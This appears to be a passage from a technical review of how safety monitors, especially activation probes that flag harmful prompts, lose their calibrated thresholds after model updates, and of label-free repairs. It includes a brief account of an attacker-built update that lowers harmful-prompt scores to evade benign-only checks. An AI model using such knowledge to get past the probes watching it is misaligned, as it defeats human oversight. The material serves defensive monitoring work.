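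An attack that gets past all of these stays in the benign set. If the next release recognises such attacks, it scores them highly and they take up the top ranks. The calibration then raises the raw threshold, which cancels part of the improvement. Checking the highest-scoring "benign" events by hand before each release should catch many of these attacks. There are few to check, because at Cisco's rates only 100 of 100,000 benign events score 0.50 or more.

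The labelling models can also make the opposite mistake and take odd but legitimate requests for attacks. The benign set then loses some of its highest scores, as it did when Bashari and colleagues discarded them without checking, and customers get more false alarms than the scale indicates. A new detector is likely to give the same requests high scores, so engineers can't rely on it to reveal the mistake.

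### Changes in legitimate use

The scale also loses its meaning when benign traffic changes. Berlin acknowledges this but treats it as a need for fresh data, since it would affect any calibration method. Still, the stability of benign traffic was the main reason for building the scale on benign events. If a customer introduces an AI coding agent whose harmless requests are full of system commands, the FPR at 0.50 might rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and no one could tell from the calibrated scores that they had become less reliable.

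Cisco ships a single transform with each release, whereas Sift and Feedzai fit one to each customer's scores, so Cisco's FPR can differ between customers even when traffic is stable. A company whose employees study attacks may have many times the promised FPR at a threshold of 0.50, while a bakery's order bot may have almost no false positives. A separate transform for each customer would fix this, but by Cisco's rule of thumb, estimating an FPR of 0.1% to within 50% would take about 16,000 benign events from that customer.

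Cisco's release process could expose a mismatch between the benign set and real traffic before a new version blocks anyone's work. Swanda and colleagues install each new version of the guardrails next to the old one and, like Sift, run it in shadow mode first. They compare FPR, recall and the share of requests flagged, then move customers over gradually and can return them to the old version. The comparison has to cover the complete guardrails because their verdict also depends on the hand-written patterns, and a false alarm from one of those adds to the FPR without passing through the calibrated score.

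### Beyond the highest benign scores

The scale includes FPRs too low for the fitting data to measure. On PyPI, a score of 0.85 stands for an FPR of 0.001%, or one benign event in 100,000. Fewer than one of the 59,706 fitting events would be expected to score that high. Below the lowest observed FPR, Berlin's software extends a straight line through the last two points of the curve, so the threshold for 0.85 can depend on the two most unusual benign events in the set. Siffer and colleagues' tail fits are already uncertain with 20 scores, and this line uses only two. Berlin recommends a larger benign set for anyone who needs such low rates, which by Cisco's rule means about 1.6 million events.

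Tied scores can raise the lowest nonzero FPR that a threshold can achieve. Berlin reports a case in which 24 of the 59,706 benign payments share the highest score, so the FPR jumps from zero to 0.0402%. This was presumably a different detector from the one that produced 13 alarms at 0.01%, since such a tie would have made that result impossible. More benign data wouldn't help. The customer would need a detector with finer scores or have to accept one of the two rates.

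### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

None of these calculations involve attacks, so they can't show whether a release detects them. A detector that gave every payment a random number could do as well as a real one in the card test. At 0.50 it would flag the intended 0.1% of benign payments, but also just 0.1% of frauds.

Cisco says that the method does not replace tests of detection quality, and Swanda and colleagues include recall among their conditions for a release. But measuring recall requires labelled attacks, which are mostly old, a problem Berlin avoided by using only benign events. The team adds to the labelled attacks by collecting reports of new techniques every night and generating training examples. If a technique is missing from both the reports and the labelled data, a new release can miss it completely and still meet its recall target.

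## Guardrail probes after the language model is updated

In the cases so far, a threshold lost its meaning because someone replaced the monitor or the traffic changed. A guardrail probe, an activation probe that flags harmful prompts, can also fail because someone replaces the language model it reads.

### How an unchanged probe gives a new score

For each prompt, a linear probe averages the internal states of one layer over the tokens. From the resulting numbers h₁, h₂, … it computes

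score = b + w₁(h₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂(h₂ − m₂)/s₂ + …

The weights w and the offset b come from training. Each pair m and s is the mean and standard deviation of one of the numbers, measured on the old model over the training prompts. After an update, only the h values change.

Suppose the state had just two numbers, measured in standard deviations, with probe weights of 1 and 2. An update that raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1 leaves the score unchanged, while one that raises both by 1 adds 3 to the score. The score changes only when the state moves along the direction of the weights, so a large change inside the model can leave it unaffected while a smaller one can push thousands of harmless prompts over the threshold.

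Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The threshold transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, AUROC on the reasoning models changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, but the share of harmless prompts with alarming wording that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. Tsatsos used the probes' default threshold, which isn't set to give a particular FPR, so the rise is more informative than the level.

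Small numerical differences don't cause this. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size or numerical precision flips fewer than one in a thousand of a probe's verdicts on prompts. During generation, these differences can change which words the model picks, and the probe's verdicts change almost only where the words do. Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types of graphics processor and found that the false positive rate at a frozen threshold stayed within 0.3% of its old value at every layer they checked.

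### Duan's benchmark: do the rankings survive?

In June 2026, Duan published a test of frozen probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test covers twelve model updates and four monitors, which detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Five of the updates are forms of quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. The other seven use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small add-on modules instead of the original weights. Three of these keep the modules separate, three merge them into the model, and one, called QLoRA, trains them on a quantised model.

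With six layers and five versions of each probe, the design has 2,880 cells. Three kinds of quantised model weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan calls a probe stale if its AUROC drops by 0.05 or more, or ends up below 0.70.

Quantisation did little damage. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of cells had the large drop, and none fell below 0.70. The large drop occurred in 43% of cells after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA, and 13.75% of cells fell below 0.70 after each. Merging the modules made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how the operator serves them.

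These percentages come from fewer independent observations than there are cells. The 720 LoRA cells come from six training runs, three for each model, and the merged cells reuse the same six. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA, 40% to 47%, treats every cell as a separate trial, so another set of training runs could easily give a result outside it. The difference from quantisation is too large to be explained by the small number of runs.

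The monitors also differed, and the order depends on the measure.

| Monitor | Cells with an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more | Median AUROC change | Median recall change at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 57.1% | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 21.0% | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 7.9% | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

Personal-data probes had the largest drop in AUROC, but high-stakes probes lost the most recall at a 1% FPR. The recall figures are rough because each monitor was tested on at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% FPR allows one false alarm.

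Most of the information that the old probes lost was still in the updated model. New probes that Duan trained on the updated states in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also trained a predictor that uses facts available before the update to estimate which probes will lose the most, so that an operator with little time can test those first.

None of this shows how many false alarms an operator would get. Recall at a 1% FPR uses a threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the updated model, but an operator who keeps the old threshold no longer knows its FPR.

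### Freezing the threshold as well

Shire and Kim measured the false positive rate at frozen thresholds in November 2026. For each of 16 public updates, they trained a probe on the model before the update, set the threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of a calibration set of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the updated model. They used two data sets for two of the updates, which makes 18 combinations of update and data set. All the models are open and have at most about 9 billion parameters.

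The work has two phases. In the first, six updates turn a base model into a chat model, and a seventh replaces the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Both models in each pair receive the bare text of the prompt, and most of the prompts come from the safety data set Aegis 2.0. In the second phase, eight updates start from an instruction-trained model and one starts from a base model. The instruction-trained models receive each prompt in their usual chat format, and all the prompts come from the data set WildGuardMix.

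In the first phase, 1,000 benign prompts determine the threshold, so it is about the tenth-highest score. To average out chance differences between splits, Shire and Kim divided the benign prompts between calibration and testing in 1,000 different ways. They call a cell damaged if the FPR on average at least doubles (the probe "fails closed") or falls to half or less (it "fails open").

The FPR at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cells in the first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in 2 of the 9 cells and fell by at least half in 1. The table shows a selection of these results.

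| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0) | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
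| OLMo-2-7B, last chat stage | 1.06 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) Among 10,000 prompts of which 50 are harmful, the probe would have gone from catching about 20 harmful prompts with 100 false alarms to catching about 40 with 1,500, and its precision would have fallen from 16% to under 3%. The TPR also rose in all ten cells where the FPR doubled, so the probe could still detect harm, but it wrongly flagged more prompts from benign users.

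The last row shows the opposite and more dangerous case. On the same 10,000 prompts, the Mistral chat probe would have caught 37 of the 50 harmful ones before the update and 18 after it, while false alarms fell from about 100 to about five. An operator who counted only complaints from blocked users would think the update had improved the guardrail.

Neither shows up in AUROC, which moved by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cells, and none of the cells is classified as stale under Duan's criteria. The damage also occurred when Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, with the FPR at least doubling in 7 of the 9 cells of the first phase.

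The counts are less certain than the largest cases. In four of the ten cells where the FPR doubled, the average ratio is between 2.1 and 2.4, and the range over the 1,000 divisions includes values below 2. A slightly stricter definition of damage would have excluded these four cells.

The FPR can also rise sharply on one kind of prompt while the overall FPR changes little. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the overall FPR rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On one layer of Mistral-7B, changing from the base model to the chat model raised the flagged share of these prompts from 5% to 48%.

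Duan's large AUROC drops are harder to reconcile with these results. Shire and Kim ran nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own, and the median AUROC change was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. This may be partly because Duan pooled six layers, whereas Shire and Kim's main results use the layer where the probe worked best before the update. On other layers, the base-model updates lowered AUROC by up to 0.106. The two papers also use different models, prompts and ways of reading the state, and Shire and Kim don't explain the difference. Updates can evidently damage rankings too, but checking only for that would miss the failures in the table.

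### A shift and a stretch

Most of the change in FPR comes down to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Shire and Kim's two-moment model moves every old benign score to

μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the frozen threshold. It shifts and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape.

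If the benign scores follow a normal curve, a threshold with a 1% FPR lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of benign prompts reach it. If the spread also grows by 20%, the distance shrinks to 1.83/1.2 = 1.52 new standard deviations, and the FPR becomes 6.4%.

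| Change in benign scores | FPR, 1% threshold | FPR, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Up by half, spread 20% wider | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 1.6% |

If the harmful scores go through the same shift and stretch, AUROC does not change.

The same shift multiplies a 1% FPR by 3.4 but a 5% FPR by only 2.5, because the normal curve falls off more steeply further out. Shire and Kim found this pattern in their cells. The FPR at least doubled in ten cells at the 1% target but in only five at 5%. The other five had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 at 1% and between 1.6 and 1.8 at 5%, so they fell below the doubling cutoff without changing much. A looser target isn't necessarily safer, though. Shire and Kim also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by more after the update than before.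 They could detect damage in two of seven updates at 1% and in six of seven at 5%. They can't say why the two tests disagree.

The two-moment model's FPR ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of the 63 cells tested from the second phase (90.5%). These cells covered the chosen layer and six others for each update. A simpler model that shifts the scores without stretching them was that close in 46 cells.

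The two-moment model was right in 57 of the 63 cells, but predicting no change would have been right in 41, because the FPR in those cells changed by less than a factor of 1.5. In the other 22 cells, the two-moment model was right in 17 and the pure shift in 9, which still supports the idea that the stretch matters. The two-moment model also takes its new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose FPR it then calculates, so it can only explain a change after the fact.

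### Checks that need no new labels

A practical check has to use what the operator already has, which is the updated model and the benign prompts that set the threshold. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check runs those stored prompts through the new model, takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and compares two areas under a normal curve:

estimated ratio = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

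Here T is the frozen threshold and Φ is again the standard normal CDF. The check raises a flag if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. If the scores are normal and their spread stays the same, an upward shift of 0.27 standard deviations doubles a 1% FPR. This test is fair, unlike the test of the two-moment model, because Shire and Kim measured the real FPR on other prompts.

They compared it with four alternatives. The AUROC rule applies Duan's two limits to labelled prompts that the operator has kept. A direct count gives the number of stored benign prompts that reach the threshold before and after the update. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the old and new CDFs of the benign scores. Average thresholded confidence is an existing way to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels. The comparison covers 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from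 the first phase, about 103 of them damaged.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 0% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | under 10.2% |

The AUROC rule flagged two cells in total. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates, because it reacts to a change anywhere in the distribution. With 1,000 scores from each model and the usual 5% significance level, it flags an update when the CDFs differ by about 0.06 at any point. For normally distributed scores, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations is enough to trigger a flag, although it raises a 1% FPR only to about 1.5%.

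These false flags matter more when most updates are harmless. Suppose 30 of an operator's 90 updates do damage, the same proportion as in the second phase. If the rates in the table carry over, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would flag 29 damaging updates and 27 harmless ones. The estimated-rate check would flag 28 damaging updates and 6 harmless ones.

The direct count does about as well as the estimated rate and is much simpler. However, it starts from only the ten or so stored prompts that reach the threshold before the update. The estimated rate uses all 1,000 scores, but assumes that a normal curve describes their upper end well enough. For Qwen2.5-7B, it missed about two of three damaged layers on average.

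Comparing the two models' internal states does not reliably show whether a probe will keep working. A standard similarity measure that equals 1 for matching representations never fell below 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet the false positive rate tripled. Tsatsos likewise found that the angle between the old and new directions was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

The estimated rate and the direct count use only benign scores, so neither can detect an update that lowers the scores of harmful prompts and leaves the benign ones unchanged. Shire and Kim built such updates, as an attacker who controls the new model might. In three of five attempts on one of three categories of harm, they cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. Testing the probe on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts from each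 category caught all three of these updates, but they devised that test after seeing the attack succeed. An operator who finds a changed FPR can often correct it by resetting the threshold on benign prompts, but this restores only the FPR.

### Which predictions came first

Shire and Kim wrote down many of their predictions before they had the results. Before any test score from the second phase existed, they had fixed the rule for choosing that phase's nine updates and the criteria for judging the two-moment model. The model had to come within a factor of 1.5 on at least 80% of the 63 cells, do better than the pure shift, and match the real ratios on average. It met all three criteria. Their prediction that no rival check would match the estimated rate on both columns of the table also held.

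The headline counts lack this protection. Shire and Kim chose the limits of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores of the first phase, and classified the 18 cells once they had all the scores. The registered plan for the estimated-rate check specified how to score it but included no predicted value.

The authors also kept the registry themselves, as dated entries in a private repository. Readers have to trust the dates or ask for the server log, which the authors offer on request. The registry doesn't appear to have been pruned to favour successes, though. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, and the paper reports the 32 that failed, found no support or were refuted. At least 16 of these 32 had predicted a larger effect than the data showed.

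### Does the kind of update matter?

The two phases can't establish that turning a base model into a chat model ruins a threshold while later updates are fairly safe, because they differ in several other ways. The first phase mostly used different prompts, gave chat models bare text that they don't normally receive, and averaged the internal states over different tokens. Shire and Kim also chose the first phase's updates without a written rule.

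The input format also causes problems within the second phase. In three of its nine updates, the text around the prompt changed along with the weights. The FPR doubled in two of those three updates and in none of the six that kept the format. When Shire and Kim had the probe read only the last position of the input and chose its layer again, the probe failed open instead on two of the three updates and was no longer damaged on the third. So even the direction of the failure can depend on how the probe reads the prompt.

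Their fine-tunes give a cleaner comparison, since the starting model, test prompts and format stay the same. They trained Mistral-7B on general instructions or on safety data for 25, 100 or 400 steps. After 25 steps, the frozen thresholds missed the 1% target by a typical factor of 1.6 across the layers with general instructions, and about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set. More training did not make the miss worse. They had predicted that the safety data would cause larger misses at all three lengths, and it did, but each result comes from a single training run.

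Changes in the model's internal states may explain this. On one layer, 25 steps of safety training moved the average benign state by 51 units, where a unit is one standard deviation of one of its 4,096 numbers. Only about 4% of that distance, or 2.1 units, was along the probe's direction. General training moved the state by 29 units, but only 0.04 units along the probe's direction, towards "harmless". Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, but they do not claim to have shown the cause.

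*The Base Case*, an anonymous submission to ACL Rolling Review made public on 13 October 2026, shortly before Shire and Kim's paper, independently follows probes through successive training stages of two other open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. By Shire and Kim's account, it agrees with their main finding that rankings survive while a threshold set for a 5% FPR drifts. It also finds that updates to a model that has already had some chat training move the threshold less than updates to a base model. Shire and Kim's OLMo-2 results show the same pattern, with an FPR ratio of 5.9 for the first stage after the base model and about 1.05 for each of the next two. However, the first OLMo-2 stage is also where the input changes from bare text to a chat format, so either the training or the format change could explain the larger shift. The same is true of the finding in *The Base Case* unless the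 format was kept fixed there.

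## Repairing a probe's threshold without new labels

After an update, the operator of a probe has the new model, the benign prompts that set the threshold, and unlabelled traffic. Shire and Kim tested four repairs that need only these and the prompts that trained the probe. Their main tests cover the nine combinations of update and data set from the first phase, seven with prompts from Aegis 2.0 and two from WildGuardMix. The table gives the FPR after each repair as a multiple of the 1% target.

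| Repair | Prompts it uses | FPR ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | Stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Re-set the threshold | Fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Carry the threshold's rank across | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| Carry the threshold's rank across | Traffic, 1% harmful before, 5% after | 0.12–0.31 |
| Re-estimate the input statistics | The probe's training prompts, half of them harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
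| Re-estimate the input statistics | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.74–24.36 |
| Realign the internal states | Stored benign prompts | Off by a factor of more than 1.5 in 6 or 9 of 9 cases, depending on the map |

### A new threshold from the old benign prompts

The simplest repair is to leave the probe unchanged, run the 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model, sort the new scores and set the threshold at about the tenth-highest. This is Berlin's calibration for a single threshold, and it works however the update has changed the benign scores, because it uses only their ranks. It also worked for the small neural network that Shire and Kim tried in place of the linear probe, where it brought the FPR to between half and twice the target in all nine cases.

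The figures in the table are averages over the 1,000 divisions of the prompts, but an operator resets the threshold only once, on one set of prompts. Shire and Kim put the standard deviation of the resulting FPR at 0.31 percentage points, the same as for conformal p-values with a reference set of this size. To be 95% sure of keeping the FPR at or below 1%, an operator would have to set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, which would lower the average FPR to 0.5%.

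The operator has to keep the text of the stored prompts, because their old scores are no help with a new model. The prompts also have to resemble the benign prompts for which the operator set the original target. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that matching on benign prompts from a different population leaves the FPR off target. Fresh prompts would be more up to date, but someone has to check that they are benign. In the experiment they came from data that already had labels, so the good result doesn't show that an operator can take them straight from traffic.

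A shortcut keeps only the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores. It places the new threshold as many standard deviations above the new mean as the old threshold was above the old one:

new T = μ₁ + (T − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

This shortcut relies on the score distribution keeping its shape. Shire and Kim tried it on a different kind of monitor, which scores prompts by similarity. On Qwen2.5, the TPR fell to 0.3% or less on most layers. On Mistral, the FPR was instead 3 to 55 times the target. The shortcut needs the same pass through the new model as fully resetting the threshold, so there is little reason to use it.

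### A restored FPR with a lower TPR

Re-setting the threshold gives the TPR that the frozen probe can achieve on the new model at a 1% FPR. In seven of the nine cases, this TPR was close to or above its value before the update. Both exceptions involve the Mistral-7B update from base to chat model.

| TPR, Mistral-7B | Before the update | After, old threshold | After, re-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
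| Aegis 2.0 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 71.3% | 89.4% | 62.6% |

The Aegis probe loses more than half of its detections between the second and third columns. Most of that loss comes from cutting the FPR from 15% back to 1%, and the operator never chose to accept so many false alarms in exchange for those extra detections. The difference between the first and third columns is a real decline in the probe. On WildGuardMix, that decline is nearly 9 points of TPR, although AUROC fell by only 0.004.

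Operators who have kept labelled harmful prompts can measure this decline without new labels by scoring those prompts again. They can then decide whether to accept a higher FPR or train a new probe. A new probe may not help much. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, the AUROC typically rose by only 0.002, though that average covers many layers and the gain at a 1% FPR could be larger.

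A contaminated reference set can sharply reduce the share of harmful prompts that the repaired probe detects, so an operator has to control who can add to the set.

### Carrying the rank across in traffic

Quantile transfer does not need benign prompts. The operator takes 1,000 prompts from ordinary traffic and finds the rank of the old threshold among their scores under the old model. The new threshold is the score that has the same rank under the new model. This is Sift's quantile map applied at a single point. Like Sift's map, it keeps the alert rate fixed, but the operator of a guardrail probe wants to keep the FPR fixed.

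The two goals nearly coincide if the traffic stays the same and harmful prompts are rare. Take a probe with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1%, in traffic that is 1% harmful. It flags

0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.39%

of prompts. If the update leaves the TPR at this alert rate unchanged, the FPR has to stay at 1% too. If the TPR falls, benign prompts fill the places that harmful ones have vacated. For the Mistral update on WildGuardMix, where the TPR dropped from 71% to 63%, the same calculation gives an FPR of about 1.08 times the target. That is close to the top of the reported range.

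The repair breaks down when prevalence changes between the two samples. Suppose 5% of prompts are harmful in the sample that the new model scores. With the operating point unchanged, harmful prompts alone would account for 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of traffic, which is already more than the 1.39% that the transfer allows. The threshold therefore has to rise until fewer prompts of both kinds reach it. If the TPR falls to 22%, then

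0.05 × 0.22 + 0.95 × FPR = 1.39%

which gives an FPR of about 0.31%. Out of 10,000 prompts, the probe flags 139 in both periods. Before the change, it catches 40 of 100 harmful prompts. Afterwards it catches 110 of 500 and misses 390, whereas a threshold that held the FPR at 1% would have caught 200. Sift's shop missed frauds under a rolling percentile for the same reason.

The measured TPRs agree well with this account. At a given alert rate, the TPR is highest when every alarm is correct, so it can't exceed the alert rate divided by the prevalence. The table compares this ceiling with Shire and Kim's results, assuming an original TPR of 40% on Aegis and 70% on WildGuardMix.

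| Harmful share after the update | Aegis, ceiling | Aegis, measured TPR | WildGuardMix, ceiling | WildGuardMix, measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 20.5–22.9% | 34% | 31.2–32.0% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 3.7–5.0% | 6.8% | 6.1–6.6% |

At 25% prevalence, the repaired probe misses at least 93% of harmful prompts, and nearly all of its few alarms are correct. If prevalence instead fell from 5% to 1% between the samples, the threshold would drop too low. If the TPR then rose to 54%, the FPR would rise to about 2.4%.

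An operator can prevent this by running the same traffic prompts through both models, so that the number of harmful prompts is the same for both. Shire and Kim did so in the test with steady prevalence. This method requires keeping users' prompts, but a company that has promised to delete them may have only the old scores to compare with new traffic. Using the same prompts also doesn't help if they come from an unusual week and the operator later relies on the alert rate they produced.

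### Re-estimating the probe's inputs

The probe's means m and standard deviations s come from its training prompts, and a model update can make them obsolete. If the update adds 3 to one of the numbers in the internal state for every prompt, the old mean for that number is 3 too low and every score shifts. Restandardisation runs a reference set through the new model to compute new values of m and s, and keeps the weights, the offset b and the threshold. The new mean is also 3 higher, so the shift cancels.

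This worked fairly well with the probe's own training prompts as the reference set. The FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target, and for all seven Aegis updates Shire and Kim could not distinguish the gap between the FPR and the target from the gap before the update. Over those seven updates, replacing only the means achieved about 76% of the improvement.

The same procedure did much worse on traffic with 1% harmful prompts. The FPR was 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis, and 21.9 and 24.4 times the target on WildGuardMix. In eight of the nine cases, this was worse than no repair. The exception is presumably Mistral-7B on Aegis, where the FPR without repair was 15 times the target.

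The cause is the mix of prompts in the reference set. Half of the training prompts were harmful, so the original means lay midway between the average benign state and the average harmful one. A prompt at that midpoint scored b. Most benign prompts scored below b, and the operator took those scores into account when setting the threshold. In ordinary traffic almost all prompts are benign, so the new means lie close to the average benign state. An average benign prompt now scores about b, so every score has risen by nearly half the distance between the two classes' average scores.

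A rough calculation gives the right size of error. If benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold with an FPR of 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, and a TPR of 40% puts the harmful mean 0.25 below the threshold. The two means are then 2.07 standard deviations apart. Restandardising on traffic that is 1% harmful raises all scores by 1.02 standard deviations, just under half that distance. The threshold is then 1.31 standard deviations above the benign mean, and 9.5% of benign prompts reach it.

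The repair raises the FPR more on WildGuardMix because the probe separates the classes better there. A TPR of 70% implies a distance of 2.85 standard deviations between the classes, so the scores rise by 1.40 and the FPR becomes about 18%. This calculation leaves out the change in s, which may explain why the measured error is even larger. Part of the spread in the training prompts comes from the difference between harmful and benign prompts. Traffic has little of this variation, so the new s values are smaller, and dividing by them stretches the scores.

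Shire and Kim found the same overshoot with a purely benign reference set, so the few harmful prompts in the traffic can't be the cause. A reference set with more harmful prompts than the training set would lower the scores, and the probe would flag too little. Restandardisation therefore needs a reference set with the same mix of harmful and benign prompts as the one that produced the original statistics. The training prompts have this mix and are already labelled, but an operator who bought the probe may not have them.

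### Mapping the new states onto the old ones

Realignment is meant to undo the update's effect on the model's internal states. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits, for each layer, a matrix A that turns the new model's states into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to A times the new state. This requires the old model, or its saved states for those prompts, but no labels.

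Duan tried this on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need a repair, and realignment succeeded in the other 111. Success meant regaining at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. That standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal data, which needed a repair in 51 of 54 cells, ended with an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As a control, Duan fitted maps on shuffled pairs, which match one prompt's new state with another prompt's old state. Those maps made the probes far worse, so the recovery depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

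Shire and Kim checked how realignment affects the FPR at the old threshold. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix, so they tried both ridge regression and the Procrustes method. Ridge regression minimises the squared error between mapped and old states, with a penalty on large coefficients. The Procrustes method finds the best rotation or reflection, which keeps all distances between states the same. They fitted both on the stored benign prompts, for the nine cases of each phase and for their nine fine-tunes.

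| FPR off target by a factor of more than 1.5 | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

AUROC held up in all of these cases, with or without realignment, so the ranking didn't need repair. Realignment also didn't reliably correct the quantity that was wrong.

Duan's success and this failure are compatible, because a map can put the prompts back in the right order and still leave all scores slightly too high or too spread out. The error that remained after the Procrustes map was of this kind, since the two-moment model reproduced the new FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in all 81 tests.

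Ridge regression may do worse because its predictions tend to lie too close to the average, especially when a map between states with thousands of numbers is fitted on 1,000 prompts. If the mapped benign scores were 10% less spread out than the old ones, a 1% FPR would fall to about 0.5%. Shire and Kim's registered prediction of how much the spread would shrink under each method was wrong, so this explanation is uncertain.

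Realignment is still useful when an update has damaged the ranking, which a new threshold can't repair. The operator can realign first and then re-set the threshold on the mapped scores of benign prompts, preferably not the ones used to fit the map. Even for rankings, Duan's perfect record may not generalise. Shire and Kim report that *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2027 conference, found that label-free alignment recovers much of the gain from retraining the probe, but sometimes falls short of a retrained probe or leaves the probe worse than before.

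### Two worlds with the same scores

Quantile transfer went wrong because a rise in prevalence looks like a change in the model. Shire and Kim cite a general result of this kind from another anonymous ICLR submission, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, which studies probes that predict the errors of models that read images and text. The paper shows that no map computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update, where calibrated means that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% probability.

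Suppose the probe with a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 1% flagged 139 of 10,000 prompts before an update and flags 217 of 10,000 afterwards. One possible explanation is that the update raised the scores of some benign prompts. Another is that the update did not affect the probe, but users sent more harmful prompts. Both could produce the same 10,000 scores, with only the labels differing, so the scores alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

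| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 177 | 97 |
| TPR | 40% | 40% |
| FPR | 1.79% | 1.00% |
| Precision | 18% | 55% |

Any procedure that uses only the scores must produce the same output in both worlds. It can't give the right probability for the flagged prompts in both, since 18% of them are harmful in one world and 55% in the other. It also can't set the right threshold in both, because an operator with a 1% target should raise the threshold in world A and keep it unchanged in world B. Quantile transfer brings the count back to 139 in both worlds, which is roughly correct in world A but loses detections in world B.

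Other methods simply assume a different world. A standard way to estimate prevalence takes the old TPR and FPR as given and solves the formula for the alert rate:

prevalence = (alert rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With an alert rate of 2.17%, the prevalence formula gives (0.0217 − 0.01)/(0.40 − 0.01) = 3%, which is exactly right in world B but three times too high in world A. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a practical case, a probe that signals when a video model has seen enough to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 13.8% at the old threshold and 86.8% at one chosen for the benchmark. According to the paper, the prevalence formula can't repair the threshold, because its input is the alert rate at the wrong threshold. A repair with labels helped only where the share of positive cases had changed, and made accuracy slightly worse where it hadn't. An operator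 would need the prevalence in the new data to know which situation applies.

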